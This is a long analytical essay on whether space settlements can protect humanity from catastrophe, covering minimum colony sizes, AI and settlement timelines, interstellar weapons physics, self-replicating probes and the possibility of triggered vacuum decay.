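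Jean-Marc Salotti asked whether settlers cut off from Earth would have enough hours in the year for all the work. Some jobs, such as producing food, grow with the population. Others, such as running a power plant or a smelter, take much the same effort for ten people as for a hundred. In a simplified version of the calculation, each settler can work c hours a year and needs v of them for personal upkeep, while the jobs of fixed size take F hours a year in total. A settlement of n people can survive if n(c − v) is at least F, so the minimum population is F/(c − v). With 2,500 hours available per settler, 1,500 needed for upkeep and 110,000 hours of fixed work, the minimum is 110. These round figures were chosen here to match Salotti's result, but they show how sensitive it is to upkeep time, since raising upkeep to 2,000 hours doubles the minimum to 220.

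Inbreeding and genetic diversity set the other two limits. Frédéric Marin and Camille Beluffi found that 98 people could start a voyage lasting over six thousand years if strict rules governed who had children together and how many they had. Cameron Smith recommended 40,000 people. He assumed they would choose their own partners, wanted them to arrive with most of their original genetic diversity, and allowed for a disaster on the way that killed a large share of them. Smith's allowance for a disaster seems right for a settlement meant to survive catastrophes, but frozen sperm and eggs could supply much of the diversity a smaller group would lack, and they would add almost no weight.

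All four estimates largely leave out how many people an industrial economy needs. New Zealand has about five million people and can't make many of the parts it depends on. Norse Greenland had about eighteen times Salotti's 110 people, and air and water it didn't have to produce, but it still failed. A settlement of 110 could perhaps survive on simple, rugged equipment, but it would have little chance of replacing a modern computer or an advanced medicine. In space, it also couldn't fall back on village farming as Vanuatu could.

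### Settlement dates and AI dates

In a 2019 paper, Kevin Cannon and Daniel Britt modelled how to feed a population on Mars as it grew to a million people. Its diet was plants, insects and meat grown from cells, produced mostly in lit tunnels. They found that the population could produce all its own food after about a hundred years, but would need large imports until then. In a footnote to *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?* (2023), the philosopher Joseph Gottlieb takes this hundred years as the minimum time for building a self-sustaining colony of that size, since it would at least have to produce its own food.

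It is a reasonable minimum for a million people under Cannon and Britt's assumptions, but a backup for humanity could be much smaller. Feeding Smith's 40,000 would take 4 percent as much food. One commenter on *Security Among The Stars*, an essay on settlement and extinction, thought it plausible that by 2050 to 2060 a colony could outlast a catastrophe on Earth and send people back.

Nobody yet lives beyond low Earth orbit, where crews rely on supply ships. Current plans are for outposts. NASA's 2026 schedule has astronauts landing on the Moon in 2028, and a US executive order of December 2025 calls for the first parts of a permanent base there by 2030. China aims to land people on the Moon by 2030 and to have a basic research station there by about 2035. In February 2026 Elon Musk announced that SpaceX had moved its main effort from Mars to the Moon. He thought a "self-growing city" was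 possible on the Moon in under ten years but would take more than twenty on Mars. Musk's dates have often slipped, and a growing city could still depend on Earth for a long time.

Very capable AI is forecast to arrive much sooner. In its "Q3.5 Timelines Update" of November 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed its development. Even if it arrived twenty years later than that, it would come before a Martian settlement could feed a million people, and probably before any settlement could survive on its own. Settlements will therefore almost certainly come too late to protect anyone from the first very capable AI systems, and could at most protect people from later ones.

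### Settlements run by machines

If superhuman AI comes before space settlements, it could also build them. Another commenter on *Security Among The Stars* thought self-sustaining colonies were unlikely in the next sixty years without something like superhuman AI first, and guessed that very good shelters on Earth would give most of the same protection for far less money. The reply was that people in a bunker can ruin its isolation by leaving a vent open, whereas in a space settlement the vacuum outside would make the same mistake immediately dangerous. That is a fair point about discipline, but a habitat can also fail slowly, for reasons its crew can't see, as happened in Biosphere 2.

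Robots need no oxygen, so they could build a habitat and run it empty for ten years while engineers on Earth monitored the air for a slow leak or an unexpected reaction with the walls. Robots could also reduce the number of people required. In the simplified version of Salotti's model, the minimum would fall from 110 people to 32 if machines did half the work. If they did nine-tenths of it, five people would be enough, and the limits would then come from genetics and from what the machines need.

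Advanced processors are what robots on Mars would need most, and they are also the hardest thing to make. Today they come from a few enormous factories with suppliers in dozens of countries, so the robots could probably produce iron, glass and bricks long before they could produce processors. Processors are light enough that a settlement could stockpile decades' worth. But it would still depend on imports, like the people on Henderson, who could go on for a long time without new stone blades but couldn't replace them locally.

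AI might also shorten this period by designing simpler chips and smaller factories. The gain would be large, because a settlement that could make its own processors would lose its main reason to keep trading with Earth. But nobody has built a chip factory that small, and it is unclear whether the obstacle is a shortage of good ideas or the number of pure materials and precise tools required.

Even if every settlement could make its own parts, they would still depend on the same design. The cheapest way to run ten settlements is to copy one tested system ten times, including the AI that controls the air. A fault in that system would be a correlated risk, which extra copies do not reduce, as the backup formula implies. Even without hostile intent, an error in how the AI estimates soil respiration could suffocate all ten crews in the same year if the settlements had started at the same time.

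Settlements could buy different systems or keep older versions in reserve, which would require more testing and more spare parts. They could also train people to run everything by hand, but they would need enough people to do it. In the simplified model, a settlement where machines do nine-tenths of the work needs five people while the machines are running and 110 when they stop. To survive the loss of its AI, the settlement would therefore have to be as large as if it had never had any.

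## Physical calculations on weapons and self-replicating machines

Rendall expects settlements in space to have time to prepare for an attack, while Stone expects attackers to win in the end. Physics can settle part of this disagreement, because it limits how fast a weapon can travel and how accurately it can be aimed, and sets a minimum on the resources needed to launch it.

### Warning time

Suppose someone launches a projectile at speed v towards a settlement at distance L. It arrives after a time L/v. Light from the launch arrives after L/c, where c is the speed of light, so anyone in the settlement who sees the launch has a warning of

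L/v − L/c = L(1/v − 1/c).

| Speed of the projectile | From Mars to Earth (225 million km on average) | From the nearest star (4.24 light years) | From the Andromeda galaxy (2.5 million light years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of light speed | 1.9 hours | 38 years | 22.5 million years |
| 50% | 12.5 minutes | 4.2 years | 2.5 million years |
| 90% | 83 seconds | 5.7 months | 278,000 years |
| 99% | 7.6 seconds | 16 days | 25,000 years |
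| Beam of light | none | none | none |

These warning times are upper limits. If nobody notices the launch, L is the distance at which someone first detects the projectile. If telescopes first detect a projectile at the distance of Pluto, and it is moving at 90 percent of light speed, it arrives a little over half an hour later.

A beam gives no warning, but the target has time to move before it arrives. An attacker at distance L sees where the target was a time L/c ago, and the beam takes another L/c to get there, so the target has 2L/c to move. If a habitat changes its velocity by 1 metre per second, a slow walking pace, an attacker on Mars who aimed at its old course would miss by 1.5 kilometres. From the nearest star the miss would be 268,000 kilometres, and from Andromeda about a thousand times the distance between the Earth and the Sun.

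Distance therefore gives more warning of projectiles and makes beams less accurate, but across the solar system it has little of either effect. People there are protected today because rockets are slow. A spacecraft takes about seven months to reach Mars, and the fastest ever flown, NASA's Parker Solar Probe, reached only 0.06 percent of light speed.

In Earth orbit, even slow weapons arrive within minutes or hours. Goodman, in *Offensive Dominance in Space*, argues that attackers already have the advantage there because of advances in weapons, spacecraft movement and supply, and the tracking of other people's spacecraft. He also thinks the US Space Force could offset this by putting more of its effort into defence, so the advantage comes partly from what governments choose to build.

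### War between two galaxies

In 2025 the AI researcher Beren Millidge worked out how a war between the Milky Way and Andromeda might go, and the podcast host Rob Wiblin later retold the analysis for a wider audience. The analysis assumes that each side uses the energy of its whole galaxy and has reached the limits of technology, and that nothing travels faster than light. The two galaxies are close neighbours, so the case is about as favourable to an attacker as a war between large galaxies can be.

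The attacker's first weapon is a laser. Millidge imagines powering it with collectors around huge numbers of stars and focusing about 10^35 watts on a spot a few hundred kilometres wide in the other galaxy. Blowing the Earth apart takes roughly 10^32 joules. Wiblin says the beam would deliver that energy in a few microseconds, but these figures give about a millisecond.

Millidge's beam needs a much larger array than he allows for. Light of wavelength λ from an array of width D spreads to a spot about λL/D wide at distance L. At a wavelength of 1 micrometre and a distance of 2.5 million light years (2.4 × 10^22 metres), a 300-kilometre spot requires an array roughly 10^11 metres wide, two-thirds of the distance from the Earth to the Sun. Millidge writes of arrays thousands of kilometres wide, which are more than ten thousand times too small. An array 5,000 kilometres wide would produce a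 spot nearly 5 million kilometres across.

Even with this correction, 10^35 watts spread over the larger spot would break up the Earth within minutes. A civilisation that has built a Dyson swarm, a vast number of solar collectors orbiting a star, could conceivably have an array of the right width, since a swarm at Mercury's distance from the Sun would be about 1.2 × 10^11 metres across. Its emitters would have to stay in step to within a fraction of a micrometre across that width and fill much of it, because a sparse array sends most of its light outside the central spot.

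In Millidge's scenario, the defenders take hydrogen out of their stars and share it among billions of habitats, which burn it for fuel and change course at random to avoid being hit. Wiblin quotes Millidge comparing an attack on them to "trying to punch holes in a fog". If a habitat changes its velocity by 30 metres per second, about the speed of a car on a motorway, it could be anywhere in a disc one light year across by the time a beam arrives from Andromeda. Sweeping that disc with enough energy to vaporise a tonne of iron per square metre would take about 80 days at the full 10^35 watts. An attacker could do that for one habitat, but doing it for a billion would take more than 200 million years.

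Projectiles can hit moving targets because they carry sensors and correct their course on the way. At 90 percent of light speed, a one-kilogram projectile carries as much energy as 28 million tonnes of TNT. But projectiles give warning, and a defender only has to push them off course. Giving that projectile a sideways speed of 12 metres per second a day before impact would make it miss by 1,000 kilometres. The pressure of laser light alone could do this with about one fourteen-millionth of the projectile's own energy, if all the light hit it.

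The defender must also destroy the projectile's sensors or thrusters, or it will steer back on course. The attacker can keep projectiles cold and dark, surround them with decoys and have them split into many pieces near the target. The defender can spread thin clouds of dust along the likely routes to damage anything moving that fast and make it glow. Millidge thinks the defender has the advantage, though he admits that this depends on how well the attacker can hide projectiles and the defender can find them, which is harder to calculate than energy.

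The third weapon is an invasion fleet, which Millidge thinks is the least promising. Ships that need to stop at their target have to carry fuel for braking, which makes them far heavier at launch. Their exhaust points at the defenders and could stay visible for thousands of years. When they arrive, they face an enemy that can draw on all its industry. Millidge expects such a fleet to be useful only late in a war. It would consist of small self-replicating machines that slip through gaps in a damaged defence and build weapons from the wreckage.

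He concludes that defenders have a strong advantage in conflicts between galaxies. An attacker would use more resources over millions of years than it could hope to gain, so only one that wanted destruction for its own sake would have much reason to attack.

### Smaller and younger settlements

Millidge's conclusion assumes that the two sides are equal and have both prepared. He thinks a first strike could destroy most of a young civilisation's industry if that industry is around fixed stars. He also thinks the defender has only a small advantage in wars between neighbouring star systems, because the attacker's targeting information is years out of date rather than millions of years.

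A settlement in a dome on a moon of Jupiter has none of the defences he describes. It can't change course, and anyone can predict its position far into the future. It has no lasers to deflect a projectile and no network of telescopes to find one. Building them would take industrial capacity that a young settlement needs for air, food and spare parts. Wiblin makes the same point about humanity as a whole, which he says has all its eggs in one basket. He thinks people could almost certainly put backups on random orbits around the Sun within a thousand years.

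This weakness matters less while all settlements are equally primitive. None could accelerate a projectile to a tenth of light speed, and a missile on an ordinary rocket would take months or years to arrive. The danger is greatest when one settlement is far ahead technologically. A settlement that had lasers powered by a Dyson swarm while the others still lived in domes could destroy them all within hours, even across the solar system.

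### How probes multiply

Warning time and deflection matter less against a weapon that can copy itself. A self-replicating probe brakes as it approaches a star and lands on an asteroid or small moon. It unfolds solar collectors, extracts metals and other elements from the rock, and uses them to build tools, then larger factories, then copies of itself and the means to launch them. The blueprint takes up little room, since a gram of DNA can hold almost 10^21 bits.

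Nobody has built a self-replicating machine, though *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales* (2013) suggests that advances in 3D printing may make one possible in the coming centuries. Engineers have made fairly detailed designs. The most conservative, published by Robert Freitas in 1980, was a 500-tonne replicator that would need 500 years to copy itself, mostly because it would collect fuel slowly. By contrast, a one-gram acorn grows into an oak that makes more acorns, using only sunlight and surrounding materials. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, take 30 grams as a reasonable weight for a future replicator and keep Freitas's 500 tonnes as an upper limit.

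If every probe makes one copy and both go on copying, the number of probes doubles each time. Starting from one probe, 37 doublings produce 137 billion and 38 produce 275 billion. The galaxy has between 100 and 400 billion stars (Armstrong and Sandberg use 250 billion), so that is about one probe per star. Even at Freitas's rate, 38 doublings take only 19,000 years.

Travel time would keep the probes from spreading that quickly. In 19,000 years, a probe moving at a tenth of light speed covers 1,900 light years, about a fiftieth of the galaxy's width. Crossing the galaxy would take it a million years. Long before then, most probes would be in places where others had already taken the raw material.

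Travel time largely determines how fast the probes spread only if they make long flights or copy themselves quickly. If each flight covers a distance h at speed v and each stop to copy lasts a time r, the front advances at an average speed of h/(h/v + r). If the probes fly 5 light years at a time at a tenth of light speed and stop for 500 years, the front averages 0.9 percent of light speed and takes 11 million years to cross the galaxy, nearly all of it spent copying. If they fly 5,000 light years at a time, the stops add little time and the crossing takes about a million years.

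Armstrong and Sandberg favour very long flights. A replicator would build a launcher at its first star and send probes from there to a huge number of other stars at once, so two or three generations would be enough to reach nearly every star in the galaxy. That would leave little room for Hanson's selection for speed, and fewer chances for copying errors.

### Reaching other galaxies

Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, who also wrote the paper on backup copies, calculated what it would take to send replicators to every galaxy within reach. The energy would come from solar collectors orbiting the Sun, known as a Dyson swarm, built with material from Mercury. Machines would start with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface and use the power to mine the planet and launch the material into orbit, where it would be made into more collectors. These would power more mining,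 so growth would be exponential. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a tenth of the energy goes into lifting material, half of the planet is suitable for collectors, and each batch takes five years to process and put in place. On these assumptions, Mercury would be gone after 31 years, most of it in the last four.

The launcher stays behind, but each probe has to carry its own fuel for braking, and the fuel needed rises steeply with speed. A fission rocket needs a starting mass of about 31 tonnes to stop a 30-gram replicator travelling at half the speed of light. At 99 percent of light speed, the starting mass would have to exceed Jupiter's, so the fastest probes have to use antimatter.

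| Braking rocket | Launch speed | Launch weight | Galaxies within reach | Probes sent to each | Launch energy, as time the whole swarm must run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% of light speed | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 2 | 30 minutes |
| Fusion | 80% | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 2 | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kg | 4.1 billion | 40 | 2.3 hours |

With Freitas's 500-tonne replicator, the times rise to between about 900 and 11,400 years, which is still very short compared with journeys of millions or billions of years.

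Armstrong and Sandberg name the efficiency of the rockets and the amount of dust between galaxies as the weakest parts of their calculation. Dust matters so much because the number of probes needed for one to get through is e^(dAρ), where d is the distance, A the probe's cross-section and ρ the density of dangerous grains. For the fastest probes, the exponent is about 3.4, which gives 31 probes. With ten times as much dust, the exponent would be 34, and reaching each of the farthest galaxies would take about 700 trillion probes.

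The formula also makes their heavier probes look doubtful. They assume that a probe can fold into a cross-section of one square centimetre for the journey, but a 35-tonne probe that narrow would be 18 kilometres long even if it were solid uranium. A probe of more practical shape would need shielding, which they mention as a possibility but do not include.

Dust is much denser inside a galaxy than between galaxies. Armstrong and Sandberg concede that it may prevent probes from launching directly from the Sun to other galaxies, in which case the probes would first have to stop at staging points outside the Milky Way. Flights between stars within the Milky Way are far shorter, and probes can make them more slowly, which makes braking easier and collisions with dust less damaging. Even if the estimate for other galaxies is much too optimistic, a single settlement with one star's energy could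 probably send machines to every star in the Milky Way.

### Probes that prey on other probes

Copying errors might seem to offer some protection. If a few probes mutated and began taking others apart for materials, these predators might keep the total number down, as foxes do with rabbits. Forgan (2019), in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*, tested this as an explanation for why nobody has seen any probes.

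At each star, the number of ordinary probes R and the number of predators P follow

dR/dt = bR(1 − R/K) − aRP

dP/dt = gRP − mP.

Ordinary probes multiply at rate b until they approach K, the number the star can support. Predators destroy them at a rate that depends on how often the two meet. Predators multiply by consuming ordinary probes and break down at rate m. Forgan linked 500 stars into a network, with some probes of both kinds always travelling between neighbouring stars.

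In Forgan's basic case, each star can support 20,000 ordinary probes. Without travel between stars, the populations settle at R = m/g, which is 1,000 ordinary probes at each star, alongside about 430 predators. That is 95 percent fewer ordinary probes than each star could support, but still half a million across the 500 stars. In other runs, where conditions varied from star to star, the populations rose and fell without settling, and large populations still survived. He concludes that predators would not reduce the number of probes enough to hide them.

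Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, object to Forgan's assumption that predator probes can live only on other probes, because a mutated probe could probably still mine asteroids. They add a term AP to the second equation. If A is larger than m, the predators multiply even without prey. Once there are more than about b/a predators, the ordinary probes decline and never recover. The predators replace them and spread about as fast as the originals would have.

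Chen and colleagues advise designers who want probes to spread not to add a switch that stops a probe from collecting materials when it has mutated too far to recognise its own kind. Linking the two functions makes it more likely that one error damages both and creates a predator that can eat only other probes. That would bring back the predator-prey dynamics in Forgan's model and stop the exponential growth. People who feared replicators would want the switch, although Forgan's results suggest that a great many probes would survive even with such predators.

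Predators built to hunt self-replicating probes would have trouble catching those that had already left. Wiley argues in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011) that ordinary probes spread in all directions at top speed. Predators start later, travel no faster, and must also stop to copy themselves, so they occupy a smaller region than the probes do. A predator that stopped less often might catch up in one direction, but not in all of them.

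The same geometry can protect people. A commenter on *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* suggested that probes flying apart at close to light speed could act as lifeboats that no later disaster would catch. This holds for replicators no faster than the lifeboats, but a disaster that spread at light speed, as vacuum decay would, could catch the lifeboats. If it started from the same place ten years after a lifeboat left at 99 percent of light speed, it would reach the lifeboat about 1,000 years after the lifeboat's departure. Only lifeboats so far away that the expansion of the universe had cut them off would escape.

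### Whether an advanced civilisation could stop replicators

In the June 2025 essay *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, Stone puts the chance that self-replicating machines could end a galactic civilisation at 75 percent. Stone can't conceive of any defence against a probe that has weapons as advanced as physics allows and redesigns itself to beat the defences it observes. Stone expects offence always to win once neither side can improve its technology or find more resources, but admits that this is a minority view among people who have discussed the question.

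Lukas Finnveden replied in a comment that Stross's story of a probe with lasers is about killing civilisations before they have advanced technology. He thought an advanced civilisation could probably watch for weapons replicators were building and destroy them before they became dangerous. He considers offence less than 50% likely to dominate in space, partly because defenders can move unpredictably, as Millidge's do. Another commenter on *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* thought a civilisation with even one Dyson swarm would be almost impossible to wipe out unless current physics is badly wrong.

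Stone's argument from redesign is weaker than it looks. If technology has reached its limit, a replicator can't invent a weapon that the defenders don't already know about. If it hasn't, the defenders can redesign their machines too, and have had longer to study their own star system. But replicators can choose where to attack, and those that hold a hundred systems can send everything they have against one. The outcome then depends less on how clever the replicators are than on how many systems they have taken before anyone fights them.

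Stone has since moved closer to Finnveden. Stone writes in a later essay that physics probably favours the defender, and that replicators may be easy to defend against unless someone releases them into uninhabited space and they have time to grow there. The two now nearly agree about settled systems, and the argument has moved to empty ones.

An empty system could become dangerous within decades. In Armstrong and Sandberg's calculation, machines that start with one square kilometre of panels complete a Dyson swarm in 31 years. Suppose the nearest settlement is L light years away, sees the first panels and immediately sends a force at half the speed of light. The light takes L years to reach the settlement and the force takes 2L to make the journey, so the force arrives 3L years after the panels appeared. From 4.24 light years away, it arrives after about 13 years, 18 years before the swarm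 is complete. From more than about 10 light years away, it arrives after the swarm is complete, when the replicators have as much power as any settlement around a similar star. A laser beam would arrive after only 2L years, but that would still be too late from beyond 16 light years.

That assumes the settlement notices the panels on the first day. To make out something one kilometre wide at 4.24 light years, it would need an array of telescopes about 20,000 kilometres across, pointed at the right place. The probe's arrival might be no easier to spot. Millidge expects braking ships to be visible for thousands of years, but he is considering large fleets. Armstrong and Sandberg think an observer would be lucky to notice a small replicator braking, because the burn would be so short. Searching nearby isn't easy either, since the asteroid belt alone has about a million bodies more than a kilometre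 wide, and a 30-gram machine could land on any of them.

Millidge's result also puts defenders at a disadvantage if they reach a region late. He finds that whoever holds a region and has prepared it is very hard to remove, and this applies equally to hostile machines and people. Wiblin infers that the long-term division of the universe depends on a fairly short period of settlement, in which each galaxy goes to whoever gets there first. A reckless settlement whose replicators took the empty systems around its neighbours might never need to attack them, because it would have more energy and material and they would have nowhere left to expand.

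Defenders could prevent this by putting machines in the empty systems before anyone else did. Armstrong and Sandberg describe "police probes" that would sit unobtrusively in uninhabited places and stop others from building there. A probe already in the system would see new construction within hours and could act while the intruder was still small. A settlement at the edge of explored space would need its probes to travel ahead of any replicators, since probes that started behind couldn't catch up.

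The guards would also need technology about as good as the intruders', which is a problem for some of the survivors on Rendall's list. A settlement that refused all signals, or one that had given up modern technology, could not stop a probe that landed on the far side of its moon and began to dig, so it would depend on guards that somebody else had built.

The guards would also have to self-replicate to cover billions of systems. A copying error could turn some of them into the kind of machine they were meant to stop, and Chen and colleagues' model suggests that mutants that could still mine for themselves would displace the originals. Exact copying would prevent this but would also put any mistake in the original instructions into every system.

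## Vacuum decay, the quiet sky and what physicists expect

Settlements might defend themselves against replicators, because the machines need time to arrive and build, but vacuum decay would leave no time for a defence. Particle physicists don't know whether vacuum decay can happen, and it is harder still to determine whether anyone could cause it.

### How empty space could decay

Several fields fill all of space, and a vacuum is a state in which small changes to them can't lower their energy. Scientific American's *The Quantum Bubble That Could Destroy the Universe* compares this to a boulder at the bottom of a valley. If there is a deeper valley beyond the next hill, the boulder is only metastable, so it is safe from small pushes but not from large ones. Quantum physics also lets a field "tunnel" through the hill at random without a push, though this is usually very rare.

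The change would begin in a tiny bubble. *Destroying the universe*, an online essay, likens it to the gas bubbles in a fizzy drink, which redissolve if they are too small. A bubble of radius R has an energy of about

E = 4πR²σ − (4/3)πR³ε,

where σ is the energy that each unit of wall area costs and ε is the energy that each unit of volume releases. Below R = 2σ/ε, growing costs more than it releases, and the bubble shrinks. Above that size, growing releases more than it costs, and the bubble expands without limit.

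The energy released pushes the wall to nearly the speed of light. In the simplest model, a bubble that starts at rest with radius R has a radius of √(R² + c²t²) after time t, so the first light from it is never more than about R/c ahead of the wall. For the bubbles that current particle physics suggests, R is roughly 10^-25 metres, so the warning would be about 10^-33 seconds whether the bubble started on the next moon or in the Andromeda galaxy. A projectile, by contrast, gives more warning the farther it has to travel.

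Inside the bubble, particles would have different masses and chemistry would stop working. Sidney Coleman and Frank De Luccia calculated in 1980 that the interior would probably collapse under gravity. Strumia (2023), in *Triggering Higgs vacuum decay*, speculates that whoever made a bubble might contain it by firing intense beams at its whole surface. The beams would have to be in place before the bubble formed, so people in other settlements could do nothing.

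### What particle measurements imply

The best-studied candidate for a deeper valley is in the Higgs field, which gives other particles their mass. The Standard Model, the current theory of particles, predicts how this field's energy changes at values far beyond any experiment. The energy appears to turn downward at around 10^10 or 10^11 GeV. (One GeV is roughly the energy in the mass of a proton, and the largest collider reaches about 10^4.)

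Hiller, Höhne and colleagues (2024), in *Vacuum Stability in the Standard Model and Beyond*, calculated how wrong each measurement would have to be for the vacuum to be stable after all. The most important measurement is the mass of the top quark, the heaviest known particle, which physicists estimate in several ways.

| Measurement | Current value | Value at which the vacuum is stable | Gap, in standard errors |
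|---|---|---|---|
| Top-quark mass, from how often collisions produce it | 172.4 ± 0.7 GeV | 171.1 GeV | 1.9 |
| Top-quark mass, from matching collisions to simulations | 172.57 ± 0.29 GeV | 171.1 GeV | 5.1 |
| Strength of the strong nuclear force | 0.1180 ± 0.0009 | 0.1213 | 3.7 |
| Higgs mass | 125.20 ± 0.11 GeV | 127.85 GeV | 24 |

The central values all point to a metastable vacuum. But the two estimates of the top quark's mass nearly agree and differ mainly in their claimed precision, so the strength of the evidence depends on which error bar one believes. This was still true in November 2026. *Top-Quark Physics after Evidence for Toponium* (2026) puts the stability limit at 171.53 ± 0.42 GeV. The world average is about one standard error from that limit, and another published value is 2.6 standard errors from it. *Constraining the real singlet extension of the Standard Model* (2026)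 also concludes that nobody can yet rule out stability. Hiller and colleagues think that cutting the errors on the top mass and the strong force by a factor of two or three would be enough to decide whether the vacuum is stable, and a new electron-positron collider could do this for the top mass.

Even that would settle the question only if the Standard Model holds at energies a million times higher than experiments can reach. An undiscovered particle that interacts with the Higgs field could make the vacuum stable.

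A metastable vacuum would still be extremely unlikely to decay by itself. In 2018 Anders Andreassen, William Frost and Matthew Schwartz estimated its lifetime at about 10^139 years, and the universe is only about 10^10 years old. Quanta Magazine's *Vacuum of Space to Decay Sooner Than Expected (but Still Not Soon)* (2024) reports a calculation that makes decay 10,000 times faster, which barely matters when the lifetime is that long. Any danger to settlements would come from somebody triggering the decay.

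### Whether anyone could trigger it

Jordan Stone, who expects disasters of this kind to end any galactic civilisation, also led what was probably the first structured survey of physicists on the subject, reported in *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay*. Stone, Saleh and colleagues (2025) identified 105 experts, mostly from their publications on vacuum decay and related physics, and 20 of them replied.

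The respondents first estimated how likely it is that our vacuum is "in fact only metastable, so that vacuum decay is physically possible". The average was 45.6 percent, and few were close to certain. Seven gave 70 to 95 percent, largely because the Standard Model predicts metastability. Seven gave 10 percent or less, many of them because they expect the Standard Model to fail at the high energies involved. The other six chose 50 percent, often to say that nobody can know.

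The physicists then assumed that the vacuum is metastable and estimated the chance that decay could "reliably be induced (purposefully or accidentally) with arbitrarily advanced technology". Eleven of the twenty said zero and five said 90 to 100 percent. Stone and colleagues report an average of 18.8 percent, which can't be right. Five answers of at least 90 percent would alone bring the average to at least 22.5 percent, and the two middling answers they mention, 10 and 50 percent, raise that minimum to 25.5. Even a correct average would be a poor summary, because most of the answers were at one extreme and a quarter were at the other.

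The sample is small, and those who declined may differ from those who replied. Some refused because they feared headlines about dangerous colliders, and Stone and colleagues suspect that the same worry led some respondents to give low answers.

In *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, Stone gave vacuum decay a 50 percent chance of being possible and a 100 percent chance of ending a galactic civilisation if it happened. Lukas Finnveden objected that the physicists had given roughly 50 percent for whether decay is possible in principle, but thought it much less likely that technology could cause it. Stone replied that one respondent had argued convincingly that sufficiently advanced technology can do anything the laws of physics permit. Finnveden answered that physicists can describe a black hole of 10^100 kilograms, but nobody could build one, because the observable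 universe contains only about 10^53 kilograms.

Finnveden is right that the principle fails in general, but the difficulty in this case is arranging the particles, not obtaining enough material. According to Strumia, a bubble in the Higgs field needs about a thousand overlapping Higgs bosons with a total energy of around 500 joules, enough to lift a 50-kilogram sack one metre. All the bosons must arrive together, in step, in a region far smaller than a proton. When only a few particles collide, the chance of producing that state falls exponentially with the number of bosons required. Colliding many particles doesn't help either, because the heat strengthens the barrier that keeps the field where it is.

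Strumia describes two speculative ways around this. One would use at least a thousand precisely aimed beams of Higgs bosons. The other would send electrons, all spinning the same way relative to their motion, through a single point from several directions. In a simplified simulation, a strong enough stream started a bubble, but a stream 10 percent weaker did not. The process took about 20 million electrons and, in total, as much energy as five litres of petrol, but each electron had several million times the energy of a proton in today's largest collider. Strumia chose favourable conditions and says a full calculation is needed.

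These calculations also weaken one of the physicists' reasons for answering zero. Four of them argued that if anything could trigger decay, it would already have happened naturally. Hut recalls in *Vacuum Stability* that he and Martin Rees used a similar argument in 1983 to show that colliders are safe, because cosmic rays have collided at far higher energies many times without harm. Strumia estimates that such collisions may have been up to 10^60 times more common than people thought. But they involved only a few particles at once, and an ordered wave of a thousand has never occurred naturally. The harmless collisions are therefore good evidence that colliders are safe, but poor evidence about what a civilisation with a star's energy could do.

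*Destroying the universe* puts the chance that an advanced civilisation could trigger decay at about 25 percent. This combines 10 percent for the Higgs field with 16 percent for instabilities in quantum gravity, though the essay acknowledges that it has little basis for the second figure. It considers Higgs beams but not the electron streams. If a trigger exists, spreading out within the decay's reach would not help. In Ord's risk model, this danger would belong entirely to the part of the risk that grows with the number of settlements.

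### What the date of Earth's formation shows

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, explain why life's survival on Earth for nearly four billion years does not show that nature rarely starts such disasters. Nobody lives in a region that a bubble has destroyed, so all observers look back on an unbroken past, however common bubbles are. Because of this observer-selection effect, the few remaining observers would have a history like ours even if vacuum decay sterilised a typical region every 10,000 years.

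Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom get around it by looking at when planets formed. If bubbles strike at a constant rate, on average one every τ years, the chance that a region survives for a time t is e^(−t/τ). With τ at one billion years, a region would be 55 times less likely to last 9.1 billion years than 5.1 billion. Nearly all observers would then live on planets that formed early. But Earth formed fairly late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. By comparing this date with estimates of when habitable planets form, they rule out a τ below 2.5 billion years with 95 percent confidence, and below 1.1 billion with 99.9 percent confidence.

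In *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, the physicist Adrian Kent objected to the first version of the argument. An asteroid can destroy a planet only after the planet has formed. A planet that forms late is as likely as one that forms early to survive its first few billion years of asteroids, so its formation date is no evidence of how often they strike. The method works only for disasters that also stop planets from forming later. Kent's objection is correct for most disasters but not for vacuum decay, since a region that has decayed will never form a planet. For black holes and other planet-destroying hazards, Tegmark and Bostrom rely on different evidence, such as the survival of the Sun's other planets.

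Their limit therefore holds for natural vacuum decay, but they say it doesn't generally cover disasters that depend on technology. If decay requires a machine that nobody has built yet, the past rate of zero can't be used to predict the future rate. The limit also gives little reassurance about other civilisations, because it assumes a constant rate, and the number of civilisations able to build such a machine could have been zero for most of cosmic history and be rising now.

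### What the quiet sky shows

Stone argues that if aliens exist, one of them may already have started a bubble that is heading here. Nobody could check, because the bubble would arrive at the same time as its light. Slower disasters would be visible from a distance. Tegmark and Bostrom point out that a destructive chain reaction spreading below light speed would appear as a dark sphere among the galaxies. Replicators that surrounded stars with solar collectors would turn starlight into infrared heat. In 2015 the Ĝ infrared search reported on about 100,000 galaxies and found none in which a civilisation could be turning more than 85 percent of the starlight into heat.

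Replicators can probably cross space, at least between neighbouring stars, according to calculations by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg. If they couldn't, that would be the best news for settlements, because it would remove one of the main hazards that distance doesn't stop.

It is also possible that nobody else exists. Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Ord argued in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) that an empty sky is much less surprising than people think. The usual way to estimate the number of civilisations is to multiply best guesses for quantities such as the chance that life begins on a suitable planet. Their example has nine such factors, each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.2. Using the average of 0.1 for each gives a one in a billion chance per star, or about 100 civilisations in a galaxy of 100 billion stars, which makes an empty galaxy seem practically impossible.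 But drawing all nine factors at random leaves the galaxy empty 21 percent of the time, because sometimes several of them are very small and the product is tiny.

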